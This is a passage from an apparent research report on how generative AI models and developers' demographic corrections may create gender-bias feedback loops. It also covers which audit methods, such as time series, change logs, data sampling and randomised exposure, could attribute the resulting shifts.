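A fixed offset changes the direction of drift but not the gain, because the outputs still rise and fall with the pool. A fixed target breaks the loop. The outputs still affect the pool, which moves from 30% to 34%, but they no longer depend on it, so an unusual batch of photographs doesn't change the next round's outputs. The offset and the target lead to almost the same final pool, so only a disturbance would distinguish them.

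OpenAI's random insertion of gender terms in 2022 would have worked like a fixed target if it had covered every request and fully determined who appeared. If it covered only half the requests, the other half would still follow the pool, and the gain would be 0.1.

The last row describes a developer who over-reacts to skew. Suppose the developer measures the gap between the uncorrected outputs and a target *T*, and corrects by *r* times that gap:

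*y* = (*d* + *a*) + *r*(*T* − *d* − *a*)

The gain is then *w*(1 − *r*). When *r* is between 0 and 1, the correction weakens the loop, and when *r* = 1, it is the same as the fixed target. Above 1, the gain becomes negative, so a pool with fewer women than usual leads to outputs with more women than usual. With *r* = 2, women's share of the pool goes from 30% to 40%, back to 38%, up to 38.4%, and so on. The swings shrink quickly because only a fifth of the pool is generated. They would stop shrinking only if *r* reached 6, which makes the gain −1.

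Reactions with *r* above 1 do occur when someone asks a model for diversity. When Raza and colleagues asked Grok-2 for it, the CEOs it generated changed from all men to all women, twice the change needed to reach equal shares. That result doesn't show how a service would respond to a change in its own data.

A developer could also reduce the distortion itself. Taori and Hashimoto did this by training GPT-2 for five times as many steps, so that it overfitted its data and its outputs were more like random samples from that data. The final model produced an average of 0.8 quotation marks per text instead of 5.7, but its writing was less coherent and it reproduced more of its training text.

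The equations treat the distortion as constant, but the imSitu results contradict this. The model in that study raised the share of women where they were already the majority and lowered it where they were the minority. An offset that suits one occupation can therefore be far too large or too small for another. Post-training shifts like those in the OLMo models cause the same problem because they affect some occupations much more than others.

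### Quotas in a chain of models

Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024), in *Fairness Feedback Loops*, added a deliberate correction to a working feedback loop. They trained chains of up to 40 models, each learning from the previous model's outputs. Some chains passed on only labels, and others whole images.

The researchers trained one chain of image generators on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, without a correction. The later models received no new human-made pictures, and the share of the minoritized gender group eventually fell to 0%. But within five generations the pictures had also become useless for training a classifier, so this result reflects both a change in who appears and a general breakdown of the images.

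It was hard to predict which group would dominate. In one dataset of coloured digits, the images converged on a shape like an 8. The category containing that digit came to dominate, while the two colour groups, which stood in for demographic groups, stayed about equal. In a similar dataset, the images converged on a shape like a 3, and the majority group within the favoured category came to make up 60% of each training batch. Faces from FairFace, a dataset with a more even mix of races and genders, lost quality but kept their balance of groups.

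The correction, called STAR, uses quotas. To assemble a batch of training examples, the program draws a quarter to a third more than it needs, sorts them by label and group, and takes equal numbers from every combination where possible. If a combination runs short, the program fills the gap with random leftovers, most of which are likely to come from the majority. STAR can therefore meet its fixed quotas only if the earlier model has produced enough examples of each group.

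In the chains that passed on labels, STAR reduced disparities on three of the four datasets. It failed on FairFace because the generator that supplied the pictures produced too few people of most races. In the chains of image generators, quotas during the generators' training preserved group balance on all four datasets better than quotas during the classifiers' training. But the CelebA chain never reached equal shares, and its classifiers lost accuracy.

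More balanced images didn't always make the classifiers' predictions fairer, and on one of the digit datasets they led to larger disparities. Wyllie and colleagues add that quotas may lead to a small group's few examples being reused more often, which exposes that group to more of the errors that build up along the chain.

When half of the training data came from the original human-made collection, the models deteriorated much more slowly and STAR helped less. The equation for the settled pool shows the same pattern, because *w* / (1 − *w*) multiplies both the distortion and the correction. A developer whose outputs make up little of the pool therefore has little effect on it, whether its model is skewed or corrected.

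The baseline mattered here as well. When Wyllie and colleagues compared each classifier in the label chains with its predecessor, accuracy was close to 100% and fairness was nearly perfect, but both had declined when measured against the original data. An auditor who compares each new version only with the previous one could miss the entire drift.

The researchers acknowledge that these chains are a worst case because each new model trains only on the previous model's outputs. A real web crawl collects the work of many people and many models.

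### Biographies over five rounds

In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) built an occupational feedback loop. They first trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on 27,752 human-written biographies divided equally among 28 professions. In the recursive few-shot runs, the model received three human biographies from a profession as examples and wrote new ones. The researchers then trained the model further on the biographies it had written, had it write a fresh set, and repeated this for five rounds.

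To measure bias, the researchers gave the model unseen human biographies and had it choose between each person's real profession and a related one, such as nurse and physician. The gap for a profession is the percentage of men in it whom the model classified correctly minus the same percentage for women. The researchers combined the 28 gaps into a root mean square, which keeps positive and negative gaps from cancelling out.

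This gap reflects how well the model recognises a person's job, so it can show whether gender stereotypes are getting stronger. It cannot show whether women's share of the data pool is rising or falling, because it does not measure how many women appear in the model's biographies.

| Round | Gap, few-shot biographies | Gap, continued biographies | Gap, human biographies only | General knowledge score, few-shot runs |
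|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.18 | 13.18 | 13.18 | 42.1% |
| 1 | 16.36 | 15.84 | 12.57 | 40.6% |
| 2 | 18.82 | 15.37 | 11.31 | 38.8% |
| 3 | 15.64 | 15.90 | 12.44 | 29.2% |
| 4 | 13.93 | 20.37 | 12.57 | 26.9% |
| 5 | 13.45 | 19.38 | – | 24.6% |

A researcher who stopped the few-shot runs after two rounds would report that the loop had widened the gap by 43%, from 13.18 to 18.82, while one who compared only the first and last rounds would report almost no change, from 13.18 to 13.45. The gap also moved by about two points when the model trained repeatedly on human biographies alone. The increase after two rounds is clearly larger than that, but the difference between the first and last rounds is not.

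The later fall is probably not a recovery. The model's final score on MMLU, a general knowledge test with four answer choices per question, was about 25%, the score expected from guessing. Its accuracy at recognising professions fell from 80.1% to 71.7%. A model that is getting worse at the task may treat men and women more alike simply because it makes more mistakes about both.

The professions also moved in different directions, which the combined figure does not show. For attorneys, the gap in favour of men grew from 20.5 to 43.8 points in two rounds and had almost disappeared by the fifth. For nurses, the gap in favour of women grew from 8.8 to 30.3 points over the same two rounds and was still 28.7 at the end. For teachers, it went from less than one point to 25.4. Gender stereotypes about nurses and teachers were much stronger at the end than at the start, although the overall figure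 had almost returned to its original value.

The fall did not appear in the other set-ups. In the continued biographies, where the model continued a human text from its first 30 tokens, or word pieces, the gap was still 19.38 after five rounds. The researchers also ran both methods with a fresh copy of the starting model in every round, so that only the generated text changed, and the gaps ended at 17.92 and 18.90.

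Proskurina and colleagues conclude that fairness deteriorates before general ability does, and the first two rounds support this. They also warn that a developer might not notice, because perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text, improved in all four set-ups. But they calculated it on each round's own training text, so the improvement may only mean that the generated biographies had become more predictable. The general knowledge score also fell to 34.6% with human biographies alone, so repeated training on a small collection caused part of the decline.

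The experiment included no demographic correction. If a developer had added one between rounds two and three, it could easily have appeared to be the reason the gap fell.

### People as part of the loop

A model's outputs can also affect later models by changing what people believe. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot trained a model on biased human judgments and then exposed people to the model's bias. Fifty participants saw each group of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the groups were more sad, but participants chose "sad" 53% of the time. An image classifier trained on their answers chose it 65% of the time.

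New participants then did the same task and saw the classifier's answer after giving their own. They answered "sad" 49.9% of the time before seeing the classifier's answers and 56.3% of the time on average while seeing them, reaching 61.4% in the last block. When people replaced the classifier in the chain, the bias did not grow.

The amplification depended on how much useful information the training labels contained. When trained on accurate labels with a three-point tilt towards "sad", the classifier reproduced that tilt. When trained on random labels with the same tilt, it answered "sad" every time. As in the nurse example, the majority label is the best guess if nothing else distinguishes the cases. Occupation prompts that don't specify gender give a model similarly little information for choosing one.

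The financial manager experiment by Glickman and Sharot tested only one step of the loop, the effect of generated pictures on people. After seeing the pictures, participants chose women of any race about 42% of the time, down from about 46%.

Image search results can also shift people's estimates of the gender balance in occupations by about 7%, according to a 2015 study by Kay cited in *Representativeness and face-ism*. Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024), in *Online images amplify gender bias*, found that people who looked up occupations as images reported stronger gender associations than those who looked them up as text. If the same is true of generated material, a skewed image model may influence beliefs more than an equally skewed text model.

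Viewers might learn age patterns as well as gender shares. *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) reports that women appear younger than men across occupations, although US census data show no systematic age difference in the workforce. A correction that adds women to pictures of executives could leave that pattern in place, or spread it if the added women are young.

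### Exposure to balanced and female-majority pictures

Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022), in *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms*, also tested pictures that went against the usual skew. They chose four trades that few Americans know, including peruker (a wig maker) and lapidary (a gem cutter), so that participants would have little idea who does them. In one experiment, 130 people saw image search results for each trade, which showed nine men for every woman for some trades and equal numbers for others.

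Beforehand, participants tended to guess that a worker in any of these trades was a man. Afterwards, they named a woman as the more typical worker 58% of the time for trades with balanced pictures and 31% for trades with mostly male ones. When they had to choose between a male and a female applicant, they also picked the woman more often for trades with balanced pictures. In a statistical analysis, the change in whom participants saw as typical accounted for about two thirds of this effect on hiring.

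Two further experiments, with 137 and 128 participants, compared mostly male sets of pictures with sets in which seven out of ten people were women. After viewing the mostly female sets, participants saw the typical worker as a woman, expected employers to hire women, and chose female applicants more often. A single viewing produced these effects, although participants answered soon afterward and their answers didn't affect anyone's job.

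These experiments come closest to testing overcorrected images, but they used search results rather than a developer's corrected outputs, and their participants had no firm beliefs about the jobs. No one appears to have measured people's beliefs about a familiar occupation after showing them generated pictures in which a correction had raised women's share above their share of the actual workforce. A test could use CEOs, whom DALL·E 3 depicted mostly as women in one audit. Viewers might raise their estimates of the share of CEOs who are women, or they might dismiss the pictures as wrong, as many did with Gemini's historical figures.

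The experiments by Allan and colleagues suggest that the effect may depend on presentation. Advice that contradicted gender stereotypes influenced participants more when GPT-3.5 worked it into a written description than when it appeared as a bare recommendation. Corrected pictures, like the bare recommendation, usually come without explanation.

Newer research examines what people want to see, which matters because users decide which pictures to publish. Richter, Krügel and Uhl (2026), in *Users prefer generative AI to reflect real over idealized gender proportions*, asked 719 people in the United States to estimate the gender balance of six groups, including CEOs, firefighters and nurses. Each participant then looked at 11 generated pictures of ten people from one of these groups, with zero to ten women, and said which mix was appropriate. On average, their answers were close to the share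 they believed to be real. They leaned slightly towards equality for CEOs and nurses, but they did not prefer equal numbers for any group.

Participants in *Can we Debias Social Stereotypes in AI-Generated Images?* (2025) also tended to prefer familiar, stereotypical pictures, even though they said they wanted diversity. Some came to appreciate the more diverse versions after seeing them. Neither study measured whether the pictures changed beliefs about who holds a job.

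If users act on such preferences, the pictures that enter the pool will differ from those the model produced. In the programmer example, a correction of 25 points gives outputs with 45% women. Suppose users publish every picture of a man but only half the pictures of women. Women's share of the published pictures is then 29%, just below the 30% in human-made material, so the pool drifts downward despite the correction. The users' preferences could also change over time. Richter and colleagues found that people favour the shares they believe to be real, and the exposure experiments suggest that pictures can change those beliefs.

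## What a series of audits can and cannot attribute

Auditors of commercial models, unlike researchers who build a loop in the laboratory, usually have only the models' outputs at a few dates. They can show that a skew has grown, shrunk or changed direction, but few could collect the information needed to attribute that change to a loop, a correction or something else.

### The cases compared

| Case | What changed | Did the developer disclose a correction? | Did the direction of the skew change? | Can outsiders retest old versions? | Did anyone measure a loop? |
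|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 2, 2022 | Training weights, then words added to prompts | In outline | No comparable counts from before and after | Not the 2022 set-up | No |
| DALL·E 3, 2023–2024 | Instructions for rewriting prompts | In outline | Audits found opposite skews, probably through different access routes | Not as ChatGPT served it | No |
| Gemini, 2024 | Unspecified "tuning", then a new image model | After complaints, without the method | No occupational counts from February 2024 | No | No |
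| Stable Diffusion, 2022–2024 | Training data and model design | None announced for gender | No, women stayed below their workforce share | Yes | No |
| Hiring models, 2023–2026 | Whole models | No | Yes, from White and male names to Black and female ones | Only the downloadable models | No |
| OLMo models | Post-training | Yes, with data and checkpoints, though not as a demographic correction | Yes in the first OLMo, no in OLMo 3 | Yes | No |
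| Investor test of GPT-4.1, 2025–2026 | Unknown, probably how OpenAI delivered the model | No | Women stayed ahead, but the premium for French names vanished | Until January 2027, but not as served in 2025 | No |
| Laboratory loops | Share of generated training data | Set by the researchers | Depends on the experiment | Yes | Yes |

The table can't show how often bias reverses, because the directions of bias are relative to different baselines, such as the workforce for Stable Diffusion and equal treatment for the hiring models.

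Outsiders can retest Stable Diffusion and OLMo indefinitely, but neither has a bias correction that a developer can change on its own server. Most earlier versions of the services that do have such corrections are no longer available.

A gap can keep the same direction from one model to the next while shrinking in some occupations and growing in others. Gupta and Brown found that the gap between women's share of generated images and their share of the workforce shrank in historically female occupations, from 41.1 points in Stable Diffusion 1.5 to 26.0 in 3 Medium. Their overall averages imply that the gap grew slightly in historically male occupations, from 13.1 to 14.8 points.

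### Three histories behind one series

In the loop model, women's share of the outputs (*y*) is the sum of their share of the data pool (*d*), the model's distortion (*a*) and the developer's correction (*c*). Suppose auditors measure women's share of the programmers in images from four successive releases and find 17.5%, 42.5%, 47.5% and 48.5%. At least three hypothetical histories produce exactly these figures.

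| | Release 1 | Release 2 | Release 3 | Release 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women in the outputs, in every history | 17.5 | 42.5 | 47.5 | 48.5 |
| Loop: pool | 27.5 | 27.5 | 32.5 | 33.5 |
| Loop: correction | 0 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| No loop: pool | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| No loop: correction | 0 | 25 | 30 | 31 |
| Falling pool: pool | 27.5 | 26.5 | 25.5 | 25 |
| Falling pool: correction | 0 | 26 | 32 | 33.5 |

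In the loop history, the model lowers women's share by ten points (*a* = −10). A fifth of each new pool comes from the previous release (*w* = 0.2), and the rest is human-made material with 30% women. The developer introduces a 25-point correction at the second release and keeps it constant. The later increases come from corrected pictures entering the pool.

Without a feedback loop, women remain 30% of the pool, and the model lowers their share by 12.5 points. The developer strengthens the bias correction at every release after the first, and this alone raises women's share of the outputs.

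In the falling-pool history, the model again lowers women's share by ten points, but other companies' models are also adding pictures of male programmers to the web, so women's share of the pool falls. Their share of the model's outputs still rises, because the developer's correction grows faster than their share of the pool falls.

Auditing more releases would not reveal how strong the feedback loop is, because each release adds one observation and at least one unknown. An analyst can assume any distortion, starting pool and fraction of generated material, then calculate each later pool from the observed outputs. Setting every correction to *c* = *y* − *d* − *a* reproduces the series exactly. An outsider can therefore fit a strong loop, a weak loop or no loop to the same figures.

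This example also assumes perfect measurement. An auditor would need about 19,000 pictures of programmers from each of the two releases to estimate the last step, from 47.5% to 48.5%, with a margin of error of one percentage point. Most of the audits used between ten and a few hundred pictures per occupation.

### Interrupted time series

Epidemiologists face a similar problem when a law takes effect for a whole population at once, leaving no unaffected group for comparison. They often use interrupted time series analysis. *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions* (Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini, 2016) explains the method with Italy's ban on smoking in public places. The analyst estimates the trend before the ban, extends it past the starting date and compares this projection with what actually happened.

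In the form that Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2020) published as a correction, the equation is

*Y* = β₀ + β₁*T* + β₂*X* + β₃(*T* − *T*₀)*X*

*Y* is the outcome and *T* is time. *X* is 0 before the intervention begins at *T*₀ and 1 afterward. β₀ is the starting level, and β₁ is the trend before the intervention. β₂ measures a sudden jump, and β₃ a change in the trend. Using 59 months of hospital admissions, the analysis found that acute coronary events fell by 11% after the ban.

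The method could help audits distinguish a new prompt instruction from a feedback loop. The instruction should cause an immediate jump, whereas the loop should change the trend gradually, after generated material has entered the training data. But audits of AI models rarely meet the method's requirements.

Attribution first requires enough measurements. Turner, Karahalios and colleagues (2021), in *Comparison of six statistical methods for interrupted time series studies*, examined 190 published series with a median of 48 time points. The invented series has four, with only one from before the correction, so there is no earlier trend to project forward.

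Analysts also need to know when the intervention began. Italy's ban has a known start date, 10 January 2005. OpenAI says that it changes its infrastructure configuration a few times a year and that this can alter the output of an unchanged model, but Facchini found no document dating such a change between the two main tests of GPT-4.1.

Repeating a test after a short gap can at least show how much a model's results ordinarily vary. Facchini repeated the GPT-4.1 test after five weeks, and the effect of a French name changed about a quarter as much in that time as it had over the preceding year. A single repeat gives only a rough estimate of that ordinary variation.

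Simultaneous changes are the most serious obstacle to attribution. A feedback loop through training data requires a newly trained model, and developers often change the design, post-training and filters at the same time. If a hospital had adopted a new diagnostic test on the day of the smoking ban, nobody could have separated their effects using admissions figures alone.

Among several ways to deal with unmeasured changes, Lopez Bernal and colleagues describe using a control series that the intervention can't affect. An auditor who reruns a stored copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 at every date knows the model hasn't changed, so any shift in its results beyond chance must come from the measurement, such as an updated face classifier. This removes one source of error but doesn't isolate the effect of a feedback loop.

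A developer could also introduce a correction in different places at different times. If one country received it before another, comparing pictures from the two would show the correction's immediate effect. The comparison would provide little evidence about a feedback loop, because pictures from both countries could enter the same pool of training data.

A developer could also withdraw the correction for a while and see whether its effect disappears. Google's pause in February 2024 did not test this, because Google stopped generating any pictures of people when it withdrew the correction.

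### Corrections that respond to audits

Developers read audits and react to them, whereas the smoking ban did not depend on the previous month's admissions. These reactions can look like a feedback loop. Suppose a developer wants 48.75% of the programmers pictured to be women and closes four fifths of the remaining gap after each audit. Starting from 17.5%, this produces 42.5%, 47.5% and 48.5%, the same figures as in the invented series, even with no generated pictures in the pool.

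Correcting the occupations with the worst audit results can also make an ineffective correction look successful. Suppose the true share of women in a model's outputs is 30% for each of 50 occupations, and an audit samples 50 pictures of each. By chance, the lowest measured share will typically be around 16%. If the developer then applies an ineffective correction to that occupation, the next audit will probably find about 30%, and the correction will appear to have added 14 percentage points.

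Extreme scores tend to move back toward the average at the next measurement even without a correction, an effect statisticians call regression to the mean. *Closed-loop cognitive state control*, a paper on systems that monitor and adjust people's mental states, describes the same problem when extreme readings trigger an intervention. It proposes withholding the intervention at random, so that researchers can see how far extreme readings would have moved back without it. For an image service, this would mean leaving a random selection of the worst-scoring occupations uncorrected until the next audit.

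A successful audit can also make its own findings out of date. *Performative Prediction* (2023) discusses a similar effect in systems that warn schools about students who may drop out. If the warnings bring effective help, fewer of those students leave and the predictions turn out wrong. Likewise, a skew reported in an audit may disappear because the report prompted developers to correct it.

### Google's results for "CEO"

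Google's changes to its image search are an example of such a reaction. In 2015, women made up 11% of the top 100 results for "CEO", compared with 27% of US chief executives, according to the University of Washington (2015). After the study attracted attention, Google changed the gender balance of its results for "CEO" and some other occupations.

In *Has CEO Gender Bias Really Been Fixed?* (2022), Feng and Shah tested whether the improvement extended beyond the well-known query. They searched for ten of the occupations from the earlier study, with and without the words "United States", on Google, Baidu, Naver and Yandex. They collected up to 200 pictures per search and more than 18,000 in total.

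Google's results for "CEO" now included women in roughly realistic numbers. But in Feng and Shah's examples, the top results for "CEO United States" showed almost only men, and those for "CEO UK" showed only men. "CEO" and "chief executive officer" also gave different shares of women, although the difference shrank as the researchers counted more results. They conclude that search engines had fixed individual queries ad hoc.

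The evidence fits that conclusion but does not prove it. Adding a country to the query may bring up more news photographs of actual company heads, most of whom are men. According to the University of Washington, the added words also changed the gender balance on the other three search engines. The study does not show that those companies had corrected "CEO" specifically. Feng and Shah had no earlier results for the longer queries, so they could not tell whether those had improved less than "CEO" or not at all.

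Their comparison still suggests that auditors would benefit from keeping both a public list of prompts and a private list of similar ones. If women's share rises by 25 points on the public list and by five on the private one, about 20 points of the rise are specific to the public prompts. The remaining five could come from a general correction, new data or a feedback loop. The provider sees every prompt it receives, so the private list becomes less useful each time it is used. Abraham and Bucknall suggest rotating tests or giving qualified outsiders access to unpublished ones, but they expect this to reduce the problem, not remove it.

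Feng and Shah also tested a systematic correction that reorders pictures until the top results match the workforce. On their scale, where 0 is a perfect match, it lowered the skew for "CEO United States" from 0.172 to 0.021. Such a correction avoids the inconsistency of fixing queries one at a time, but it would also hide more from auditors. Once a service fits every query to a fixed target, its top results stay much the same however the underlying pool of pictures changes.

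### Access to versions and corrections

Archived snapshots let auditors run old and new versions on the same day with the same prompts and classifier. This keeps changes in measurement from affecting the comparison, but doesn't explain why the versions differ. For a hosted service, the archive would also have to include the system prompt, the prompt rewriting and the filters.

Anthropic has promised to preserve its models' weights for as long as the company exists, according to Facchini. This helps auditors only if they can use the weights. Anthropic has separately promised that the model behind a dated name will stay fixed, but that promise doesn't cover filters, routing or default settings. Another host may keep an old model available for longer. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own service on 20 April 2026, but Amazon's Bedrock service listed it for another 143 days, according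 to Abraham and Bucknall. However, hosts can add their own filters, as Microsoft does with OpenAI's models. Keeping many old versions running would also tie up expensive hardware.

Comparing a base model with its post-trained version isolates the effect of post-training, because both share the same initial training data. It can also reveal changes that a count of characters by gender would miss. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* measured how varied OLMo 3's stories were when the prompt stated the character's gender. Stories about men were 0.69 to 0.99 standard deviations more varied than the base model's, depending on the post-training stage. Stories about women were only 0.27 standard deviations more varied than the base model's after supervised fine-tuning, and not significantly more varied after the later stages.

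Comparing a base model with the finished product can't rule out a feedback loop, because the base model's training data may already include text from earlier chatbots. Many companies also have reasons not to release base models, which lack the finished product's safety training and could help competitors.

Auditors could distinguish the three invented histories if they could test the system with the correction switched off. At the fourth release, women would make up 23.5% of the uncorrected outputs in the history with the loop, 17.5% in the one with no loop and 15% in the one with the falling pool. But this test measures only *d* + *a*, the sum of the pool and the distortion. A pool fixed at 30% and a new design that reduced the distortion from −12.5 to −6.5 points would also give 23.5%.

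A developer can easily switch off a correction that adds words to prompts, but not one that has shaped the model's weights. *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors* (Wager, Chamandy and colleagues, 2013) describes a related difficulty in large software systems, where other components may depend on the one under study, so it can be unclear how the system should behave without it.

### Logs and change records

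An auditor with logs of rewritten prompts can see directly what a service added to each request. Suppose the auditor requests a picture of a programmer 1,000 times, and the service adds "woman" to 250 requests, "man" to another 250 and nothing to the other 500. If 20% of the pictures from the unchanged requests show women, and the added words always take effect, women appear in 35% of all the pictures, so the rewriting has added 15 percentage points.

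That calculation works only if the service chose the 500 unchanged requests at random. If a language model adds gender terms mainly to certain wordings, the unchanged requests are not a fair comparison. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) proves a general result of this kind for predictions that affect their own outcomes. For example, a bank that predicts a customer will default may charge more interest, which makes default more likely.

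If the same customer details always lead to the same prediction, even complete records can't in general separate the effect of the prediction from the effect of the customer's circumstances. A service that adds "woman" to every request for a firefighter would create the same difficulty. Random variation can make it possible to separate these effects if someone records it. OpenAI's random additions in 2022 would have suited this kind of analysis, but OpenAI did not publish logs of them.

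Auditors need only the logs of their own requests, which avoids exposing other users' prompts. The logs would still not show corrections made in the training data, in post-training or by filters.

Dated change records could make the invented series usable as evidence. Suppose a record showed that the developer had not changed the correction or the model's distortion since the second release. If the human-made material had also stayed the same, the gain could be calculated from the rises of five points and then one point, as 1/5 = 0.2. Without the record, the same calculation would give a gain of 0.2 even for the history that has no loop.

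Abraham and Bucknall propose that providers log changes to system prompts, filters, routing and several other components within a fixed period. Facchini proposes that every response identify the model version that produced it. A log that gave only the component and the day would be enough to date a change, so developers would not have to publish the instructions themselves.

Outsiders can date some changes by sending the same prompts frequently and watching for sudden shifts in the responses, but this doesn't identify which component changed. Such testing can also breach a provider's terms. Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's API access in July 2025 under a clause about competing products, and press reports mentioned benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns. Abraham and Bucknall therefore recommend legal protection for good-faith testing.

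### Sampling the data pool

Researchers can measure the pool directly by sampling the training data. To estimate a fall in the share of women from 27.5% to 25% with a margin of error of 2.5 points, they would need about 2,400 pictures of programmers from each date. That sample is modest, but collecting it requires access to the data at both dates.

Researchers would also have to find out where the pictures came from. In the loop history, women make up 32.5% of the third pool because four fifths of the pictures are human-made, of which 30% show women, and one fifth are generated, of which 42.5% do. If researchers could label each picture's origin, they could calculate the loop's contribution directly. If they could recognise generated pictures but not identify which model made them, they could not tell a developer's own loop from the influence of other companies' models.

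A sample of the training data would miss a feedback loop that works through people's beliefs. If photographers portray fewer women as programmers after seeing generated pictures, their new photographs still count as human-made. Developers may also refuse access to protect trade secrets, and the data can contain copyrighted or private material. An independent body could take the samples under a confidentiality agreement and publish only the shares.

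Even full access may leave the outputs unexplained, as the word counts from OLMo 3's fine-tuning data did.

### Randomised exposure

Randomisation gives the most direct evidence of a loop. Wager and colleagues propose adding small random changes to a system's outputs and checking whether they affect its later outputs. These changes are independent of trends, new designs and everything else that happens between releases, so if the later outputs vary with them, the system has feedback, regardless of the path it takes.

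For a simple loop, the strength of the feedback is

β = Cov(*next output*, *random change*) / Var(*random change*)

Suppose a developer randomly splits 200 occupations into two equal groups, then raises women's share of the pictures by ten points in one group and lowers it by ten in the other. After the next training run, the developer removes these changes. With a gain of 0.2, women's share would still differ by four points between the two groups.

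If ordinary changes between releases have a standard deviation of ten points, the standard error of β is about 10 / (10 × √200), or 0.07. A gain of 0.2 would be almost three standard errors from zero, so the developer would probably detect it. Random changes of five points would double the standard error, so the developer would need 800 occupations for the same precision. *Teaching Statistics at Google Scale* (2015) describes this trade-off, in which larger random changes improve the measurement but make the outputs worse for users.

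The method also needs more data to detect a weaker loop. If the developer's own pictures make up 2% of the pool instead of 20%, the same test would take about 20,000 occupations. Wager and colleagues tested their method on around 100,000 records from a search-engine classifier. They added artificial feedback to half of these records and recovered its approximate shape, which shows that the method can work but not that the live classifier had a loop.

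Randomising by user instead of by occupation could test how the corrections affect beliefs. A service could show corrected pictures to some consenting users and uncorrected ones to others, then ask both groups who they think holds the job. Users who share pictures across the groups would make the difference between them harder to detect, and the service would knowingly show some people a stronger stereotype.

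A developer could isolate the effect of generated training data by training two copies of a small model, one with generated pictures in its data and one without. This would require an extra training run and would miss any effect through people's beliefs or hiring. OpenAI used a similar comparison to measure the effect of its filters for DALL·E 2.

### Delivered and uncorrected outputs

For measuring exposure, only the delivered outputs matter, because nobody sees the pictures that a model would have made without its correction. If 48.5% of the programmers that a service shows are women, that is the figure to use, provided that the auditor tests the same product that users see.

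Auditors cannot tell from the delivered share alone what produced it, and the cause affects what happens next. If the developer removed the correction after the fourth release, perhaps under political pressure, women's share would fall to 23.5% in the loop history, 17.5% with no loop and 15% with the falling pool. If the developer keeps the correction and the pool continues to fall, the next release will need a stronger correction to stay at 48.5%.
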